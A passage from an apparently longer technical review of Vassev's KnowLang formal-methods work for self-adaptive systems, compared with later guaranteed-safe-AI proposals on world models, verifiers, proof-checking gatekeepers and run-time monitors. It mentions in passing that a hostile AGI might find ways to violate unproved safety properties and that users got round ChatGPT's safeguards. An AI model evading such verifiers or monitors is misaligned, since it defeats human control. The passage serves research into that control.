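The reasoner generates its own sequence of actions using a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It gives each action a reward based on the state, the goals and past results, and looks for the sequence with the highest total. If slowing an application earns 3 points, and opening a connection earns none but allows a transfer worth 5, the reasoner would open the connection despite the lower immediate reward. It can only choose from actions the engineers have defined, so they know every step it might take. The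 possible sequences are harder to review, since ten actions allow 100,000 sequences of five steps.

### What the specifications leave unproved

A KnowLang specification does not by itself prove anything about the system. Engineers would also need a model of what each action does. The BepiColombo study, the Science Clouds article and Vassev's 2018 paper on the car with a flat tyre report no completed formal verification, no measured improvement in safety and no deployed system that uses the tools. In 2015 Vassev listed a test bed, a code generator and tools for validating requirements as future work. By 2018 Lero had a first version of the test bed, which Vassev used for the flat-tyre simulation.

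ARE also doesn't specify how a system carries out its actions. `TransferApplication` is a name for code that someone else must write, and the safety of the policy may depend on that code. Suppose one machine runs two applications that use 60 and 40 per cent of its processor, and an identical machine runs one application that uses 60 per cent. The first machine is overloaded, so it transfers the smaller application to the second. Now the second is overloaded, so it transfers the application back, and this could go on forever. Each transfer relieves the machine that makes it, so the learning might reinforce this behavior. Another of Vassev's objectives starts extra machines when the whole ensemble is overloaded, but it might never apply here, because one of the two machines always has spare capacity. Nothing in the policy prevents the loop. Well-written transfer code could prevent it by blocking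 transfers to a machine without enough room, but a proof would have to include that code or state what it guarantees.

Some of the published specifications contain simpler errors. In the swarm robotics paper, Vassev and Hinchey explain that a robot is operational when its battery is not low and it is not damaged. Their code has two NOTs before the damage test, which cancel out, so only a damaged robot counts as operational. A healthy robot would then never drag a heavy victim away from radiation or build a protective wall, since both actions require it to be operational. The BepiColombo specification swaps the definitions of "started" and "stopped" for the chemical propulsion module. These are presumably typing mistakes in illustrative code, and a real project might well have caught them.

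These errors still count both for and against Vassev's approach. Two experienced authors wrote the opposite of what they meant, even in formal notation. But the notation is exact enough for a reader to find the mistake, and a program can find it too if someone uses it to check whether an undamaged robot can ever be operational.

### KnowLang in 2023

The 2015 article has ten formal definitions, all about policies and what they refer to. Hinchey and Vassev's *KnowLang* (2023) has 58, which cover all three tiers of the language. Two of the additional definitions could help with the machines that keep passing an application back and forth. An action can have preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which must hold after it finishes. Engineers could give `TransferApplication` the precondition that the receiving machine has enough room. They can also write constraints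 that forbid particular actions. But preconditions and postconditions are optional, and even if engineers include them, somebody would have to check that the code behind the action respects them.

The chapter also defines contexts, which hide details that don't matter for the task. The reasoner may treat a robot's wheel as an important part of the motion system in one context and simply as a thing in another. Hiding details makes reasoning faster, but it carries the same risk as abstraction in model checking. If the context hides the wheels, the reasoner cannot work out that the robot is drifting left because a wheel is damaged.

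Hinchey and Vassev allow the inference primitives to use algorithms based on first-order logic, a probabilistic version of it, or description logics, which are more limited languages for reasoning about concepts. The choice matters for a system that must act in time, because many description logics, unlike first-order logic, guarantee an answer, though computing it can still take a long time.

Eleven years after the 2012 paper, Hinchey and Vassev wrote that KnowLang's operators for combining several ontologies, for example by merging them, were "still under development". The chapter also includes a case study on eMobility, which its introduction describes as using KnowLang to specify and formalise an autonomous system.

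## Comparison with later proposals for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, also proposed formal methods for AI in 2016, but unlike Vassev's paper it treated machine learning as a central difficulty. Later proposals went further and aimed for AI systems with proofs of safety or numerical limits on their risk.

### The five challenges of verified AI

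Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry begin with what a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property that the system should satisfy. In the 2017 revision of their paper, they name five challenges that arise when the system contains AI. Vassev's texts touch on all five, but unevenly:

| Challenge | Why AI makes it hard | What Vassev offered |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Engineers may be unable even to list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic | Restricting a system to surroundings that engineers can survey |
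| Writing the specification | Nobody has an exact definition of a person as a camera sees one | The four-stage hazard process and ARE |
| Modelling systems that learn | A trained network is large and may keep changing | A fixed range of adaptation, but no model of a neural network |
| Building tools for training, testing and verification | The tools must handle probabilities and generate realistic data | Abstraction, symbolic model checking and test generation, but nothing on training data |
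| Designing systems that are correct by construction | Engineers lack a theory for combining learned and ordinary components | Safety requirements from the start, but no way to train a component to meet them |

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying what the whole system must do, without a separate specification for the learned component. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from every object, regardless of how its camera software works. Vassev's school rule is similar because it limits the car's speed without mentioning the learned component.

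In one later proposal, engineers look for assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee a given property and that the system can check while it runs. If an assumption fails, the system can detect that its guarantee no longer applies. Vassev's approach lacks these checks. The monitors that Vassev and Hinchey described in 2018 watch for unstable behaviour in the system, which might appear only after an assumption has failed.

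### Provably safe systems

Vassev wanted formal methods to "assist" engineers. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level ability across most tasks.

Their proposal relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware checks the proof before it runs the software or allows a physical action. For example, a delivery drone would not take off unless its flight plan came with a proof that the route avoided every no-fly zone. An untrusted AI could write both the plan and the proof, because the hardware would reject a faulty proof. Humans would keep control of the specification, and no AI would write the proof checker.

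This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a 300-line program can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Splitting a proof into parts also makes the search easier. A proof of 40 binary symbols has about 1.1 trillion candidates, but searching for each 20-symbol half separately reduces the total to about 2.1 million.

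Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, with some of that code extracted from networks, as Tegmark suggested in his talk.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that provable safety is the "only" path to controllable AGI on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a hostile AGI may find that way. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. A drone controller with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states, and the shortest proof that it is safe could be too long to find. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the description matches the machine.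 Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem, and list provably valid sensors and tamper detection among the research still to do.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gathers these and related proposals into one framework. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Tegmark and Omohundro. They cite Seshia's work from 2016 and 2022 but do not mention Vassev. They also say their three-part design is not new, and trace it to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961. Both the framework and Vassev's work draw on the older tradition of formal methods, so the similarities between them are not evidence that he influenced it.

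They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe AI system instead has a numerical safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- The **world model** describes how the AI system affects the outside world. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what might happen next.
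- The **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of AI system and world model, such as the probability that a drone stays out of a no-fly zone.
- The **verifier** calculates or bounds that number. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range, which the authors would ideally like society to choose collectively.

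Harm is much harder to specify than a no-fly zone, which anybody can draw on a map. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. By this definition, a drone causes harm if it drops a parcel through a greenhouse roof when it could have landed on the lawn. But someone still has to choose the default and put a value on each outcome, and the authors consider the definition only a starting point.

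### A delivery drone under both approaches

Suppose a drone must stay out of a no-fly zone around an airport. It flies at up to 15 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its position reading may be wrong by 5 metres.

#### Where the model of the world sits

In Vassev's approach, the model is part of the drone. A KnowLang knowledge base would contain the map, a state such as "near the zone" and a policy for turning away, and the drone would use them to decide what to do. In the 2024 framework, the world model is separate from the AI, and the verifier uses it to predict the results of the AI's actions. The verifier can then catch a bad decision even if the drone's own map is wrong, though it cannot detect an error in the world model itself.

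The world model must also describe how the drone moves, including the effects of wind and braking. KnowLang's policies name actions but leave most of their physical effects to other code, so Vassev's engineers would have to model the drone's motion separately.

#### Whether the AI may be a learned system

Vassev's drone could learn which policy works best, but engineers would write the policies and the facts behind them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check either the network or its outputs. For example, the network might propose the next two seconds of flight, and the verifier would check that path. This is much easier than proving something about every path the network could propose, and it is probably their framework's biggest advantage over Vassev's.

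#### What kind of guarantee results

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Informal testing is level 1, and a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. A completed model check of Vassev's drone could reach level 9, because it would show that failure was impossible within the model. The two frameworks differ more in what the model has to cover than in how strong the verification is.

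Suppose the world model allows tailwind gusts that add at most 5 metres per second to the drone's speed, without saying how likely they are. At the resulting maximum of 20 metres per second, the drone needs 4 metres to react and 40 to brake. Another 5 metres for position error brings the total to 49. A drone that starts braking 50 metres from the zone will therefore stay out in any gust the model allows, provided it can still brake at the assumed rate. If a gust adds 8 metres per second, the drone needs more than 62 metres and the proof no longer applies.

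The framework can also account for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A ten-minute flight with ten decisions a second has 6,000 steps. Even if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe flight is only about 99.4 per cent. To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million flights, ε would have to be about one in six billion. Vassev gives no such calculation for his figure of "up to 99%".

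#### What happens at run time

Vassev's drone would choose among its policies as situations changed, and would adjust its preferences after failures. In the 2024 framework, a monitor checks whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. If the monitor measures a gust above the limit, it hands control to a simpler backup system, because a drone cannot safely switch itself off in the air.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which the verifier only checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the drone to a safe state. It does not have to prove that the advanced controller is safe for the whole flight. The backup takes over when the drone is about to pass the last point from which the backup could stop it outside the zone. This resembles the shields that Könighofer described for learned systems. It also leaves a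 role for ARE, which could help engineers decide what the backup should do when the battery is low or a motor fails.

### Objections and replies

Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replies mainly to two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Both critics object that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. Dickson points out that formal verification of the Perseverance Mars lander covered faults in its software but not the physical landing. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because somebody must still show that the model is accurate. He would rather have people ask directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. The drone's wind limit works this way, since the proof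 needs neither a forecast nor a complete measurement of the air. This is a good answer for wind, which engineers can measure for years, but a weaker one for an attacker who fakes the satellite signal, because engineers have to think of that attack before they can allow for it. The critics' objection applies equally to Vassev, who accepted that 100 per cent safety was impossible but had no way to calculate the effect of a modelling error.

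Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a large network, but replies that guaranteed safe AI does not depend on doing so. Omohundro makes a similar point in a comment on Ammann's post. A "gatekeeper" between the network and the world would allow an action only if it came with a valid proof. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is a bigger problem for Vassev, because his approach needs knowledge that engineers can read and he proposed no gatekeeper for a system without it.

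The critics also doubt that formal methods can deal with the most serious dangers. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that machines for making DNA should require a proof of safety, which Hatfield-Dodds said would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they had never intended a machine to work out which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list, and the machine would refuse everything else. This is far more practical but narrower than the proposal in their 2023 paper, in which AI systems would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Ammann defends a more ambitious check, which would test whether any protein encoded by a virus could help it enter human cells. Even if that worked, it would not cover a sequence that encodes a toxin.

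Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally, and recommends it for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend the approach's feasibility and about advanced AI when they defend its importance. The complaint seems fair, although securing a power grid would limit the damage that a hostile AI could do. Vassev's examples have a similar mismatch. The detailed ones are cars and spacecraft, but the search engine in his 2016 abstract has to deal with natural language.

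The same commenter was wrong to think that run-time monitoring would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still holds. The complaint that the proposals lacked a working demonstration was stronger. Another commenter replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old, but the complaint also applies to Vassev's tools, which are much older.

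Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that hand-written or translated software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This is an objection to Vassev's approach and to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace deployed networks. It is a weaker objection to the 2024 framework, which can leave the network in place.

### Assuring the whole system

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers should spend less effort on making AI itself trustworthy and more on using it safely. They would treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, put external checks around them, and design the system so that no single failure causes an accident. Engineers would then set out the evidence and argument for the whole system's safety in an assurance case.

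For the drone, that means asking what else could put it in the no-fly zone. The parcel may be heavier than the customer declared, which lengthens the braking distance, or an operator may load last month's map. Checking the neural network would not detect either problem. A separate height and position limiter that used a cautious braking distance would help with the heavy parcel, but it would need its own up-to-date map.

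Bloomfield and Rushby's method becomes harder to apply as AI takes over more of the system. Ordinary software can check a drone's position, but a guard that looks for people below it probably needs AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making such a guard different from the main system, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. If a general-purpose language model does nearly everything, even defining a correct answer may be difficult.

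Vassev's hazard process was closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's approach than to the proposals for guaranteed safe AI. It started from accidents involving the whole car and worked back to what the car had to do. Unlike Bloomfield and Rushby, he did not assume that the intelligent part may fail in ways nobody can explain.

### Progress on proofs, models and specifications

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) found 31 papers that applied formal methods to at least one learned or similarly opaque component, with the number clearly rising over the survey period. Researchers used much the same mix of methods as for other robots, but made significantly more use of formal control synthesis, which generates a controller from a specification.

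Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to build the kind of gatekeeper that the 2024 framework needs. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) divided the work into three parts: a language and tools for world models, specifications and proofs; AI that helps build the models and trains controllers that a verifier can check; and applications in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. The second part was meant to answer the worry about competitiveness by producing a learned controller, tested in simulation, that had a verified limit on its risk and still outperformed controllers without such a limit.

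Dalrymple rejected the idea, held by the pioneers of AI, that humans could hard-code the language for describing the world. KnowLang is compatible with his view because, like the frameworks he wanted, it provides general building blocks such as concepts and relations, and leaves its users to describe a particular world. The greater difference is that Vassev relied on engineers to write that description, whereas Dalrymple expected AI assistants to draft it with experts in the field, and teams of humans to audit the result.

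AI has made the most progress on proof. Ammann pointed to a rise from 26 to 63 per cent in a year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

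Vassev considered limited automation a main obstacle to deductive proof, but AI can now do much of the work that once required specialists. Engineers could ask for a new proof whenever they changed the drone's software. They could also look for contradictions among their assumptions by asking the AI to prove the opposite of the safety property.

But nobody had to write a specification for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century, and it is not about the physical world. The drone's engineers have to decide how large the no-fly zone should be, which gusts to allow for and how far to trust the position reading. AI can help by suggesting gusts they forgot or cases in which two versions of a rule disagree, and people can check those suggestions against weather records and flight tests. A proof cannot replace those checks. If the airport extends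 its no-fly zone by 200 metres and nobody updates the map, the drone could fly into the added area despite a valid proof that it was outside the old zone.
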